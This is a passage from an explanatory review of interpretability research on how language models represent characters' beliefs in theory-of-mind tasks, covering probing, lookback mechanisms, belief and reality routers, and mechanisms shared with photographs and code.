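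This is a good reply if the question is whether the model has any information about what Noor believes. It is less helpful for deciding whether the model has a concept of belief, because the model might instead represent what a person last saw. In BigToM, characters usually have false beliefs because they missed a change, so what they believe usually matches what they last saw. To separate the two, researchers could train a probe on Noor's story and test it on one in which her coworker lies to her about which milk is in the pitcher.

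### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a state inside a model plays the role of a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. They wrote the standards for a model's own beliefs, so each must be adapted somewhat for beliefs the model attributes to others.

**Accuracy.** Beliefs read off a model's activations should mostly be true on topics the model can be expected to know about, because, Herrmann and Levinstein argue, true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. A belief attributed to Noor should instead be compared with what she believes, so the model's state has to mark a false statement as believed when she believes it. A probe that reads the facts almost perfectly would be right about her beliefs only half the time.

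Herrmann and Levinstein also considered asking whether a model's beliefs were reasonable instead of whether they were true, but decided that this was too hard to test. We can't avoid asking what is reasonable in Noor's case, because she is fictional. Unless the story says what she thinks, the correct answer is what someone in her position would reasonably believe. Researchers therefore need stories where human readers agree on what the character believes.

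**Coherence.** A model that believes Paris is in France should not also believe that it isn't, and rephrasing the sentence should not change the belief we read. If we can read that the model believes each of two statements, we should also be able to read that it believes the two joined by "and". The beliefs a model attributes to others should be consistent in this way within each person, but not necessarily between people. A model can represent Noor as thinking the pitcher contains oat milk and her coworker as thinking it contains almond milk without contradicting itself.

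Tests that rephrase a belief must also account for what the person knows. If Mitch doesn't know that Charly is Samantha, a model should not treat "Charly is in Baltimore" and "Samantha is in Baltimore" as the same belief of his, although both describe the same fact. But the model's state should persist through changes that make no difference to the person. Bortoletto and colleagues' results count against the models here, because ten random tokens should not affect what anyone takes Noor to believe.

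People can also have no opinion. A customer who has just walked in neither believes nor disbelieves that the pitcher contains oat milk. Zhu and colleagues' probes sort statements only into those Noor believes and those she doesn't, so they can't distinguish a statement she disbelieves from one she has never thought about.

**Uniformity** requires that the same method of reading a state work for different subjects, such as geography and arithmetic. A state would fail this standard if the direction that represents truth in the activations for cities were the opposite of the one for numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence that models do represent truth differently for different kinds of statement. They regard uniformity as partly a practical requirement, because a state we had to find again for every topic wouldn't be very useful.

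A model with a concept of belief should use the same ability for Noor and her coworker, and for beliefs about milk and about trains. Zhu and colleagues' two sets of stories provide slight evidence of this. Heads that were informative in one set were usually informative in the other, with a correlation of 0.86, but the directions within those heads were only moderately similar. In BigToM, the probes read only the main character's belief, so the results don't show whether the model would represent the coworker's belief in the same way.

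The model should **use** the state as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. It recommends the umbrella. If researchers then push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it recommends the newspaper instead, this is evidence that it was using that state as a belief.

The corresponding test for an attributed belief has two parts. If researchers change the state from oat to almond, the model should change its predictions about what Noor will say and do, but not its answer about what the pitcher really contains. Zhu and colleagues and Bortoletto and colleagues both scored the steered models on what characters believe and do. Neither set of scores measures whether the models also changed their answers about the facts, as they might if steering had simply made them prefer the outdated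 value.

### What do theories of representation add?

Yetman is interested in something more basic than either beliefs or concepts, namely what it takes for a system to represent anything at all. On this account, a state represents a feature if it meets four conditions:

1. The state carries information about the feature.
2. The system is able to exploit that information.
3. Exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in matters to do with the feature.
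4. The state plays a causal role in that behaviour.

The first condition is about mutual information, which we can estimate from Zhu and colleagues' results. Whether Noor believes a statement is a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, so the uncertainty is one bit. If a probe is right with probability $p$, the activations must contain at least

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information about the answer. The best head for Noor's belief therefore contained at least 0.25 bits, and the best head for whether the statement was true at least 0.85 bits. The first condition is met for both, but Mistral had much less information about the character in any one head.

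The third and fourth conditions rule out information that doesn't affect behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink for someone who uses it only to find their way. Steering experiments suggest that at least some of the information about characters' beliefs affects the model's answers. But the condition about robust behaviour is hard to reconcile with a state that ten random tokens can disturb, although Yetman allows that the robustness required depends on the task.

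Herrmann and Levinstein want true beliefs to explain why a model does well. Yetman disagrees, arguing that a map is still a map even if someone always holds it upside down and reliably gets lost. A model could likewise represent Noor's belief but consistently give the wrong answer because of how it uses the representation. So Mistral could represent false beliefs even though it scores poorly on them. Yetman deliberately leaves open whether such representations are concepts.

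*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* collects five conditions for representation from different philosophical theories. Besides carrying information and having effects, a representation may need to take part in ordinary patterns of reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and result from some process of selection. The evidence that models meet these conditions comes mostly from topics such as board games, colours and directions.

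If a state about Noor's belief takes part in ordinary reasoning, it should combine with what the model represents about her wishes. For example, if the model represents that she wants to serve oat milk and thinks the pitcher contains it, the model should predict that she will pour from the pitcher. The steering results on predicted actions are initial evidence of this. To test the structural condition, researchers might check whether relations between people's beliefs, such as agreement and disagreement, correspond to relations between the model's states. Zhu and colleagues' joint probe bears on this a little, since it classified with above-chance accuracy whether the character's belief matched the facts.

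The condition about selection affects what the state represents. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving things, and evolution favoured these states because they helped toads catch flies. The philosopher Karen Neander argues that the states represent small, dark, moving things, not flies. Training shapes a language model's states by rewarding good predictions of text. If a state survived training because it tracked what characters had last seen, on this view it might represent only that. But many characters in stories also believe lies, mistake one person for another or fear things that don't exist. If a state helped predict what those characters do next, training would have selected it for tracking something closer to belief.

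## How does a model work out what a character believes?

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) proposed a step-by-step procedure by which a model gets from a story to an answer about what a character believes. Probes and steering don't explain this process. The researchers tested each step by changing the model's activations and checking whether its answer changed as predicted.

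### The stories and the models

For tests like these, researchers must change one part of a story and keep the rest coherent, which is often impossible with BigToM's stories. In one, a flood follows when a gate opens, so the story makes no sense if the gate stays shut.

Prakash and colleagues wrote their own collection of stories, CausalToM, from four templates. In a typical story, Bob and Carla are working in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question might be what Carla believes the cup contains. In one template, neither character is aware of what the other does, so the right answer is "unknown" when the question is what a character believes is in the container the other one filled. The other three templates specify who can observe whom.

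The prompt makes the task easier by stating that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, so the model doesn't have to work out that rule. The stories are also simpler than Maxi's. Nobody refills a container, so a character has either a true belief about its contents or no belief about them.

Prakash and colleagues tested 15 models. Three were right more than 80 per cent of the time, both with and without sentences about who can see whom.

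| Model | Accuracy without visibility sentences | Accuracy with visibility sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88.3% | 97.0% |

They studied Llama-3-70B in the most detail and found the same procedure in the other two models. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, and the model answered the questions about all of them correctly before the intervention.

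### How a lookback works

A model processes the story before the question, and its activations at each token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. When the model processes the word "coffee" in the story, nothing in its input indicates whether a question about coffee will follow. One solution is to store information at the token where it appears, with a label that later processing can use to find it.

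Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. It works like a cloakroom, where the attendant tears a ticket in two, pins one half to your coat and gives you the other. When you return, the attendant matches the halves to find your coat.

In a lookback, the model copies one piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the *address*, goes to an earlier token that also holds the *payload*, the content the model may need later. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to a later token. When the model needs the payload, an attention head matches the pointer to the address and copies the payload to the later token.

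The matching uses the ordinary machinery of attention. If $r_t$ is the residual stream at the later token and $r_s$ the residual stream at an earlier one, the weight that an attention head gives to the earlier token is

$$\alpha_{t \to s} \propto \exp\left(\frac{(W_Q r_t) \cdot (W_K r_s)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices learned in training and $d_k$ is a constant that depends on the size of the head. The pointer and the address don't have to be identical. They only have to give a large product after the two matrices have transformed them.

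### From the story to "coffee"

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, and Prakash and colleagues traced how it arrives at "coffee".

The model first gives each character, container and drink an *ordering ID*, which marks whether it is the first or second of its kind in the story. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second. The ID doesn't depend on the word, so Carla would have the same one if her name were Maggie. Such IDs also appear outside stories about belief. Prakash and colleagues explain on the paper's website that Qin Dai's group had already found them in 2024 in models keeping track of what was in which box. Dai's group could change which contents a model assigned to a box by editing the IDs.

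The *binding lookback* finds which drink goes with Carla and the cup. At the word "coffee", the model stores the IDs of Carla and the cup as an address, with the ID of the coffee as the payload. At the final token, the colon after "Answer", the model uses the question to form a pointer from the same two IDs. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", so the model retrieves the payload. The final token now carries something like "the second drink", but not yet the word "coffee".

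In the *answer lookback*, the model uses the ID for the second drink as a pointer. The pointer matches a copy of the same ID at the word "coffee", and the model retrieves that word.

| What the activations contain | At which tokens | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| The IDs of the characters and containers | Their names in the story | 20–34 |
| Those IDs as an address, with the drink's ID as payload | The drinks in the story | 33–38 |
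| The ID of the drink that answers the question | The final token | 34–52 |
| The word for that drink | The final token | After 56 |

To test the binding lookback, Prakash and colleagues wrote a second version of the story with the same people, containers and drinks, but with Carla's sentence before Bob's. They copied the activations at "beer" and "coffee" from this version to the same words in the original. When they did this in layers 33 to 38, the model's answer changed from "coffee" to "beer". The words were the same, so the change must have come from what the model had stored with them. "Beer" now had the address of the second character and the second container, which is what the question was pointing to. In an earlier version of the paper, Prakash and colleagues reported that 14 directions in each token's 8,192-dimensional residual stream were enough to produce this effect.

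If the model finds a drink by matching two copies of an ID, the address and the pointer, then changing both in the same way should leave its answer unchanged, while changing only one should lead it to the wrong drink. Prakash and colleagues tested this by changing the IDs at the names of the characters and containers. When the change could spread to both the address and the pointer, the model still answered "coffee". When they held the activations at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer changed, it answered "beer". This is good evidence that the model uses two copies.

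The model also uses the character's ID, rather than just looking up what is in the cup. In another experiment, the question was about a container that the character hadn't filled, and changing only the character's ID turned the answer from "unknown" into the name of a drink. How the model produces "unknown" is less clear. Prakash and colleagues' pseudocode covers only cases where the pointer matches one of the addresses.

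### An answer that is right in neither story

The most telling experiment tests the answer lookback with two stories. In the original story, Bob fills the bottle with beer and then Carla fills the cup with coffee. In the donor story, Carla first fills the cup with tea and then Bob fills the bottle with water. Both end by asking what Carla believes the cup contains, so the answers are "coffee" and "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the final token's activations from the donor story into the original.

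When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because the word had already reached the final token in the donor story and they had transplanted it. But when they did this between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer".

"Beer" is the wrong answer in both stories, and the donor story doesn't mention beer. A pointer to the first drink would explain the answer, because the first drink is Carla's in the donor story and beer in the original. If the copied activations had contained the answer itself, the model would have said "tea", and if they had referred to Carla or the cup by name, it would have said "coffee".

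By these layers, the model refers to the answer by its place in the story, as "the first drink". This pointer contains nothing about Carla or her beliefs, and the model could use the same pointer to answer a question about what the bottle really contains. Anything specific to belief must be in the earlier steps, which determine which drink the pointer refers to.

### When one character can see another

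If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla can't observe his, Bob should now believe that the cup contains coffee, although he didn't fill it. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a *visibility lookback*. The model creates a visibility ID at the sentence about who can see whom. One copy stays there as an address, and another goes to later tokens as a pointer. When the pointer matches the address, the model retrieves information about Carla and adds her actions to what Bob is aware of.

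The researchers tested this with pairs of stories that differed in whether the character in the question could see the other character. Copying activations from the story in which he could see her into the model's run on the story in which he couldn't should change the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink.

| Where they copied the activations | Layers in which the answer changed |
|---|---|
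| The sentences about who can see whom | 10–23 |
| The question and answer tokens | After 31 |
| Both | After 10 |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither change is enough on its own. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the lookback takes place in these layers, and that changing only one copy of the visibility ID creates a mismatch. But the same result could arise without any matching of IDs if the later tokens receive the information gradually over several layers. At layer 27, for example, it would then be too late to change all of the information in the visibility sentences and too early to change all of it in the question. The evidence for the answer lookback is stronger, because simple copying can't explain the answer "beer".

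It is also unclear what the payload is. Prakash and colleagues suspect that it is Carla's ordering ID, which the model could use to find her drink. They blocked the second visibility sentence from drawing on earlier parts of the story, and their interventions worked less well, even in layers where the characters' IDs should already have been in place. The model must therefore bring something else it needs into that sentence from earlier in the story. But Carla is the only person Bob could be watching, so the payload could either identify her or just mark that Bob saw everything. A model that stored only the mark would make mistakes in a story where Bob can see Carla but not Dan.

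### Is this a concept of belief?

The lookbacks easily pass the test of use, since changing them changes the answers as the procedure predicts. They also do well on recombination. The ordering IDs work the same way whichever of CausalToM's 103 names, 21 objects and 23 contents a story uses. Researchers can also change the character's ID without changing the container's, so the parts can be separated and reused, as Evans's condition requires.

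The procedure also resembles the one van Gelder described in his answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. When the model reads "coffee", it builds a record that combines a character, a container and a drink, and it can later recover the drink from that record. This is evidence that the model has a concept of belief, because it is hard to see how a set of memorised reactions could produce "beer" in the experiment with two stories.

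But the recombined whole may be simpler than a belief. Butterfill and Apperly's registrations also connect an agent, an object and a property, and they would be enough to answer every question in CausalToM. In stories without the visibility sentences, even a record of who filled what would be enough. No character is ever mistaken, including about whether two names refer to the same person.

The experiments leave the other tests for a concept mostly unanswered. Characters in CausalToM acquire beliefs either by doing something or by watching someone else do it, so the model has two kinds of evidence to use. The stories never state a belief, and Steele and colleagues argue that a model doesn't need a lookback for beliefs that the text supplies. Every question is about what a character believes a container holds, so we don't know whether the same states would help the model predict what Carla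 will serve or explain why she is surprised. The prompt also begins with an instruction to track each character's beliefs, so the experiments can't show whether the model would do so without being told to.

Prakash and colleagues also studied only successful models, on stories those models got right. They needed to, because a change in an answer that was already wrong is hard to interpret. But this means we know less about failures. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right only 31 per cent of the time when the story included visibility sentences. It might lack the lookbacks, or have them but make some other mistake.

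### What BigToM adds

Prakash and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on BigToM, with Llama-3-70B. These stories are more varied, and their characters do have false beliefs. In one experiment, the right answer in the original story was "almond milk", and the answer in an unrelated donor story was "thrilling plot". Copying the final token's activations from the donor story into the original in layers 33 to 51 changed the answer to "oat milk", the other option in the original story, so a pointer to the first of two options works even when it comes from an unrelated story. Copying the activations after layer 59 changed the answer to "thrilling plot". The pattern and the layers are close to those in CausalToM.

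The visibility experiments gave similar results. Changing the sentence about what the character saw was effective up to layer 17, and changing the question was effective after layer 26. In these stories, copying activations from a true-belief version into a false-belief version, or the reverse, changed the model's answer to fit the belief in the version the activations came from. This is better evidence about belief than anything in CausalToM, where characters have either a true belief or none.

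However, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) point out in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* that the outdated value in their false-belief stories is also mentioned first. The same is true of the milk story, which begins with oat and ends with almond. A pointer to "the first milk" would therefore produce the same answers as a pointer to "the old milk". To distinguish them, we would need stories that mention the present state before the past one, or in which someone's belief was never true.

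Prakash and colleagues call the BigToM evidence preliminary, partly because they couldn't repeat all their experiments. They also found that the pointer plays the same role in both sets of stories, but the model stores it in significantly different subspaces. This counts somewhat against a single reusable ability, and it is a weakness by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity. It isn't decisive, because the two subspaces could still feed into the same later processing. A more direct test would be to copy the pointer from Bob and Carla's story into Noor's and see whether it still works.

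### Larger casts

Sahin and colleagues note that when a story has only two options, an apparent pointer might just bias attention towards one of them. They recommend stories with at least three options, or with different stored values for different people.

Prakash and colleagues also tested a story with three characters, three containers and three drinks. When the characters were unaware of each other's actions, Qwen2.5-14B used the same binding and answer lookbacks as before, which makes a simple bias between two options a less likely explanation. But none of the three models could reliably answer once the story specified who could see whom. A story with three characters has six such facts, compared with two in a story with two characters (whether Bob sees Carla, and whether Carla sees Bob). No one has been able to test the visibility lookback, the part of the procedure most related to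 other minds, in a story that would settle what its payload contains.

Ordering IDs may also become unreliable in longer stories. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave nine models lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loves what. With 20 people in a list, retrieval by position worked well near the beginning and end, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour. Many of the other answers there came from neighbouring positions.

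To make up for the limits of position, the models could also find the answer through the name in the question or through a direct pointer to the answer word. A simple mathematical model that combined all three methods matched the probabilities that the language model gave to the possible answers, with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A model using position alone scored 0.44, which was worse than assuming that every answer was equally likely.

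These lists don't involve belief, but they suggest what might happen in a story with 20 characters. If a model relied mainly on ordering IDs, it would sometimes attribute to the tenth character what the ninth or eleventh believes. If it used names instead, the experiment that gave "beer" with two characters might give "coffee" for characters in the middle of the story. Either result would be compatible with a concept of belief, since people also mix up minor characters in long novels. But it would mean that the procedure Prakash and colleagues found is only one of several ways models connect characters with their beliefs.

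### Nested beliefs

Beliefs about beliefs are a harder test of recombination. Someone who can think that Ben believes something, and that Amy believes something, should be able to think that Amy believes that Ben believes something. Many benchmarks include such questions, but *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most can be answered with a shortcut. Suppose Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch someone move a cake, and all know that the others are watching. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" then has the same answer as "Where is the cake?" In one benchmark, only 2.5 per cent of the questions with four levels of belief depended on a different event for each level.

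You and colleagues then wrote questions that all met this condition. Four leading models from 2026, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, answered without reasoning first. They averaged 73.5 per cent on questions about what one person believed, but only 20 per cent on questions with four levels of nested belief. When they could reason first, they reached 60.5 per cent at four levels. People got only 6.7 per cent of the four-level questions right, though they couldn't reread the stories. A low score at this depth is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the concept.

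On questions with four levels of nested belief, 75 per cent of Gemma 4 31B's wrong answers were correct answers to a shallower question, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks. For Qwen3-32B, the figure was 50 per cent. You and colleagues tested where these mistakes came from by hiding parts of the story from the models' attention. The mistakes usually depended on the paragraph that answered the shallower question, so the models were retrieving real information about someone's beliefs, but from the wrong level.

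They also found that information about each person reaches the final token directly from that person's name, without passing through the other names in the question. A lookback that collects ordering IDs at the final token would fit this pattern, but the IDs alone wouldn't distinguish what Amy thinks Ben believes from what Ben thinks Amy believes. Both involve the same two people, so the model must also represent whose belief is about whose. Steele and colleagues have preliminary evidence, from a single model, that nested beliefs share storage with simple ones but need a separate mechanism for selecting the answer.

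Prakash and colleagues' method could test this directly. Suppose Amy thinks that Ben believes the cake is in the tin and that Carol believes it is in the oven, but Carol actually believes it is in the fridge. If researchers ask what Amy thinks Ben believes and replace Ben's ID with Carol's in that question, a model that combines the two beliefs properly should answer "oven", while one that only looks up Carol's own belief would answer "fridge".

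## Is there machinery for belief in particular, or general machinery put to use?

In the lookback procedure, the pointer to "the first drink" isn't specific to belief, and the earlier steps may be just as general. When a model distinguishes the blue cup Anna thinks is there from the red one that is really there, it may be using the same ability it uses to distinguish what a portrait, dream or old photograph shows from how things actually are.

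Researchers have two main ways to test whether a model's machinery is specific to belief. They can disable part of the model and see which tasks it gets worse at, or they can find a part that controls answers about beliefs and see whether it also controls answers about something without a mind.

### Looking for a belief region

Neuroscientists look for brain regions that respond more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about false photographs. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, applied this contrast to 11 language models, using ten stories of each kind. In each model, they zeroed the 1 per cent of units (single numbers in a layer's output) that most strongly favoured the false-belief stories. Scores on three theory-of-mind benchmarks did not fall significantly more than when they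 zeroed units at random. Zeroing these belief units also lowered the scores less than zeroing units that responded more to hard sums than to easy ones.

Ten stories may be too few to find the right units. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, had GPT-5 write 100 stories for each condition, based on materials from four sets of brain-imaging studies, and tested 20 models. Zeroing the selected units did lower theory-of-mind scores, by more than zeroing the least responsive units. But in the models they checked, zeroing the selected units had a similar effect on a task that only requires tracking objects. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) also found that disturbing a very small set of parameters harmed not only theory of mind but general language understanding and the ability to locate information in a text.

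These results count against a self-contained module for belief, but the method is imprecise. One unit can take part in several computations, so zeroing it may damage two abilities that have little else in common. Later work in 2026 looked at much smaller parts of the model.

### One slot for the believed colour and the real one

Steele and colleagues' texts contain a belief and a fact, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is", or just "The cup is".

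To find where the model holds the colour, they used distributed alignment search, a method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced. It is a form of activation patching in which a training procedure chooses which directions to copy. If $h$ is the activation in the current text and $h_{\text{donor}}$ is the one in another text, the patched activation is

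$$h' = h + R^\top R\,(h_{\text{donor}} - h).$$

The rows of $R$ are the directions to copy. Training adjusts only $R$, not the model, until the patch reliably makes the model answer with the donor's colour.

Steele and colleagues trained one subspace to control answers about what Anna thinks, then tested it on questions about the real colour. If the subspace held only beliefs, it should have had no effect on those answers. On a scale from 0 for a random subspace to 1 for full control of the answers it was trained on, it scored 0.95 in Qwen2.5-14B, 0.89 in Mistral-7B and 0.87 in OLMo-2-7B. A subspace trained on reality controlled answers about belief roughly as well. The result also held when they replaced the colours with materials.

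They call this subspace a value slot. It holds "blue", but not whether blue is the colour in Anna's belief or the real colour. In one model, a probe on the colour words could be used to determine with perfect accuracy whether a colour came from the sentence about Anna or the sentence about reality, but the directions that control the answer don't include this information.

### A router at the question

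The model selects between belief and reality at the last token of the question. Steele and colleagues call these two perspectives frames, and they call the subspace that selects one of them a router.

To find the router, they gave the model the text about Anna's cup, followed by "The cup is". Models usually complete this with the real colour, red. They then took a small subspace from a different text, in which somebody believes that another object is, for example, green, and copied it into the last token. If the subspace contained a colour, the model should have answered "green". If it contained only an instruction to report the belief, the model should have answered "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be. The model gave the colour Anna believes every time. Copying the subspace from a text about reality changed answers about Anna's belief to the real colour.

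The belief router and the reality router are largely separate. Substituting one for the other produced at most 0.28 of the normal effect. Their directions are also close to perpendicular, with a cosine between 0.19 and 0.28, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

A trained subspace can be misleading, however. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, arbitrarily complicated mappings can match any algorithm to any network. In its experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random parameters. Steele and colleagues reduced this risk by allowing only linear subspaces and by testing predictions that the subspaces were not trained to satisfy, such as whether a subspace for belief would also control reality.

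Their best evidence that models use the routers comes from removing them while the model processes a text normally. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router reduced accuracy on belief questions from 95.6 per cent to zero, and removing the reality router reduced accuracy on reality questions from 100 to 2.2 per cent. Removing the wrong router for the question, or a random subspace, made almost no difference. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, though it was less accurate before any removal.

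In the one model Steele and colleagues tested for this, a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", so it isn't just a reaction to one verb. However, one check failed in the Qwen models. Copying the belief router into a question that was already about a belief should change nothing, but it disrupted some of the answers. Steele and colleagues think the copied activations were slightly unlike those the model normally produces for such questions.

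### Two ways to fill the slot

The sentence about Anna states the belief. In other items, the model has to infer it. For example, the model reads "Anna paints the cup blue. Ben paints the cup red. Carol sees Anna but not Ben", and has to say what colour Carol thinks the cup is.

Steele and colleagues trained one subspace on stated beliefs and another on derived beliefs, then tested each on the other kind. In Qwen2.5-14B, the stated-belief subspace kept 74% of its usual control when tested on derived beliefs, and the derived-belief subspace kept 79% when tested on stated ones. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 47% and 89%. Each subspace has eight directions, and the two share about three.

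What Carol saw matters only when the model has to derive her belief. When the researchers swapped which painter she saw, the model's answer changed in about 99 per cent of cases. When the text stated the belief and they added a sentence about what someone saw, at least 95 per cent of answers stayed the same. They conclude that the model puts a stated belief directly into the slot, but retrieves a derived one through a lookback of the kind that Prakash and colleagues found.

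This is evidence that the model meets one of the conditions for a concept, because two kinds of information about a belief lead to partly the same state. But the experiments test only those two kinds, and neither involves inferring a belief from what somebody does. The result is also weaker evidence about belief than it first appears, because the shared state is the slot, which also holds real colours.

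GPT-4o-mini's answers suggest how the two routes interact, although nobody has looked for the slot and router in this model. If a text stated a character's belief and then described a change that the character saw, the model answered according to what the character saw 91 per cent of the time. If the character didn't see the change, the model kept to the stated belief 84 per cent of the time.

### Paintings, dreams and the past

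People can say that a cup is green in a painting, in a dream, or in their memory of yesterday. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier argued that each of these phrases, like "Anna believes", opens a separate context, or mental space, in which a familiar object can have different properties. Formal theories of meaning usually treat these kinds of context separately, because different inferences are valid in each.

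*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tested which view better describes language models. The study used three models with about 3 billion parameters each and texts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." Probes could read the alternative colour in all nine kinds of context tested, including beliefs, dreams, films, the past and hypothetical situations.

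They then trained a router on one kind of context and used it on others, in a set of five kinds. To compare models, they calculated

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{cross} - \text{random}}{\text{own} - \text{random}},$$

where *own* is how often the router changed the answer in the context it was trained on, *cross* is how often it did so in other contexts, and *random* is the rate for a random subspace. For example, if the rates are 100, 83 and 37 per cent, transfer is 0.73. That was the average for Qwen2.5-3B. Falcon3-3B scored 0.71 and Pythia-2.8b scored 0.89. Steele and colleagues had decided in advance to count anything above 0.7 as a shared mechanism.

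Belief did not stand out, since routers transferred between beliefs and hypothetical situations slightly better than between most other kinds of context. Philosophers of language often see a deep difference between the two, because replacing one name for a person with another can make a true report of a belief false. The texts never use two names for the same person, so the experiments don't test whether models handle this difference correctly. The difference might appear in a part of the model that the router doesn't involve.

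These models are also smaller than the ones that can reliably work out what people believe. In the first paper, three models with about 3 billion parameters couldn't reliably derive beliefs from what people saw, while three with about 7 billion could. Four worked examples made Qwen2.5-3B much better at this task, but not at keeping a stated belief separate from a conflicting fact. The finding that belief shares its router with paintings and the past therefore comes from models that handle belief poorly. A larger model might have developed more specialised machinery.

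There is some evidence from larger models. In Qwen2.5-14B, a painting router separates the painted colour from the real one in the same way as the belief router. A value subspace trained on derived beliefs also gives nearly full control over colours that the model has to derive for a painting. But nobody has tested whether a belief router and a painting router are interchangeable at this size. Steele and colleagues say it is still unclear whether two such contexts have separate routers, because they mostly compared each context with reality. The belief router might be a router for anything other than reality.

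Larger models can also combine contexts, such as belief and the past in "Alice used to believe the cup was blue." Her past and present beliefs share a value slot but have separate routers, and neither router can replace the other. The same is true of a painting inside a belief. We would expect this if the parts recombine, as Evans's condition requires.

However, models usually failed to combine "might" with "believes". When a text said that someone believed the cup was red but might believe it was blue, models often answered "red" when asked about the possible belief. Someone who understands both words should be able to combine them.

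Steele and colleagues conclude that the model looks a value up in the earlier text when a question calls for it. So the model doesn't seem to store Anna's colour in a "slot" until it needs it. In one experiment, a cup and a bowl each had a real colour and a painted one. When the text mentioned the cup again later, probes on that word could read the cup's colours only slightly better than the bowl's, and this small advantage disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. Between the story and the question, the model may therefore have no active state that represents what Anna believes, only the information it needs to produce one.

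The model may also use different states for different purposes. In another experiment, the text gave an object's colour and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna, while red and brown things go to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, a subspace trained to change the colour the model reported had no effect on its answer about who should get the object. A second subspace, trained to change the recipient, did so every time but changed the reported colour only 32 per cent of the time. The separation was less clear in Falcon3-3B. These texts don't involve beliefs, but if the same is true of beliefs, a state that controls the model's answers about what Anna thinks may not control its inferences from her belief. That state would then not meet the requirement that one state serve several tasks.

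### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Sahin and colleagues studied how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct determines whether someone's belief is out of date. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on before its owner moves it to Juniper Lane. In another version, she sees the truck move before she leaves. The question is where Alice would go to find the truck.

They also wrote two kinds of task without any beliefs. In one, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after it moves, and the question is where the picture shows it. The other is a short Python program, and the question is what one position in the list `b` contains. If the program contains `b = a.copy()`, `b` is a separate list that stays the same when `a` changes. If it contains `b = a`, `b` is only another name for the same list, so it changes too.

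A head might affect the answer because it carries information about whether Alice's belief is out of date, or because it carries the name of a street. Sahin and colleagues used three kinds of pairs to distinguish these possibilities.

| What differs | First story | Second story | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Alice is out of date | She misses a move from Elm to Juniper. | She sees a move from Juniper to Elm. | Elm, Elm |
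| The answer | She misses a move from Elm to Juniper. | She misses a move from Juniper to Elm. | Elm, Juniper |
| Both | She misses a move from Elm to Juniper. | She sees a move from Elm to Juniper. | Elm, Juniper |

They copied the output of one attention head at a time from one story into the other, at the last token. For the pair in the first row, copying the street name would change nothing, because the street is Elm in both stories. But if a head carries the information that Alice is up to date, copying its output from the second story into the first should make the model favour Juniper, the truck's current location.

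The heads with the largest effects in this test were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of the model's 48. The heads that mattered when only the answer changed were mostly in layers 36 to 46. The first group, which we can call divergence heads, seems to detect that a representation no longer matches the world, and the second group retrieves the answer.

If these are separate steps, their effects should add up when both things change. Sahin and colleagues recorded the effect of all 1,920 heads in each condition, which gives three lists of numbers, and compared

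$$s_{\text{both}} \quad\text{with}\quad s_{\text{divergence}} + s_{\text{answer}}.$$

The correlation for the sum was 0.98, compared with 0.81 for the divergence effects alone and 0.72 for the answer effects alone. In Gemma-2-27B-it, a larger model from Google, the correlation for the sum was 0.99.

Mostly the same heads were involved when the outdated thing was a photograph or a Python list. The pattern of divergence effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and at 0.87 with the pattern for code. To test whether the heads also carry a similar signal in each case, Sahin and colleagues took 22 divergence heads they had found with belief stories. They measured the direction in which each head's output changed between outdated and up-to-date cases, then used directions from one kind of task to steer answers in another. The table shows how far each direction shifted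 the model's preference towards the other answer, as a percentage of the shift produced by the task's own direction.

| Questions about | Direction from beliefs | Direction from photographs | Direction from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
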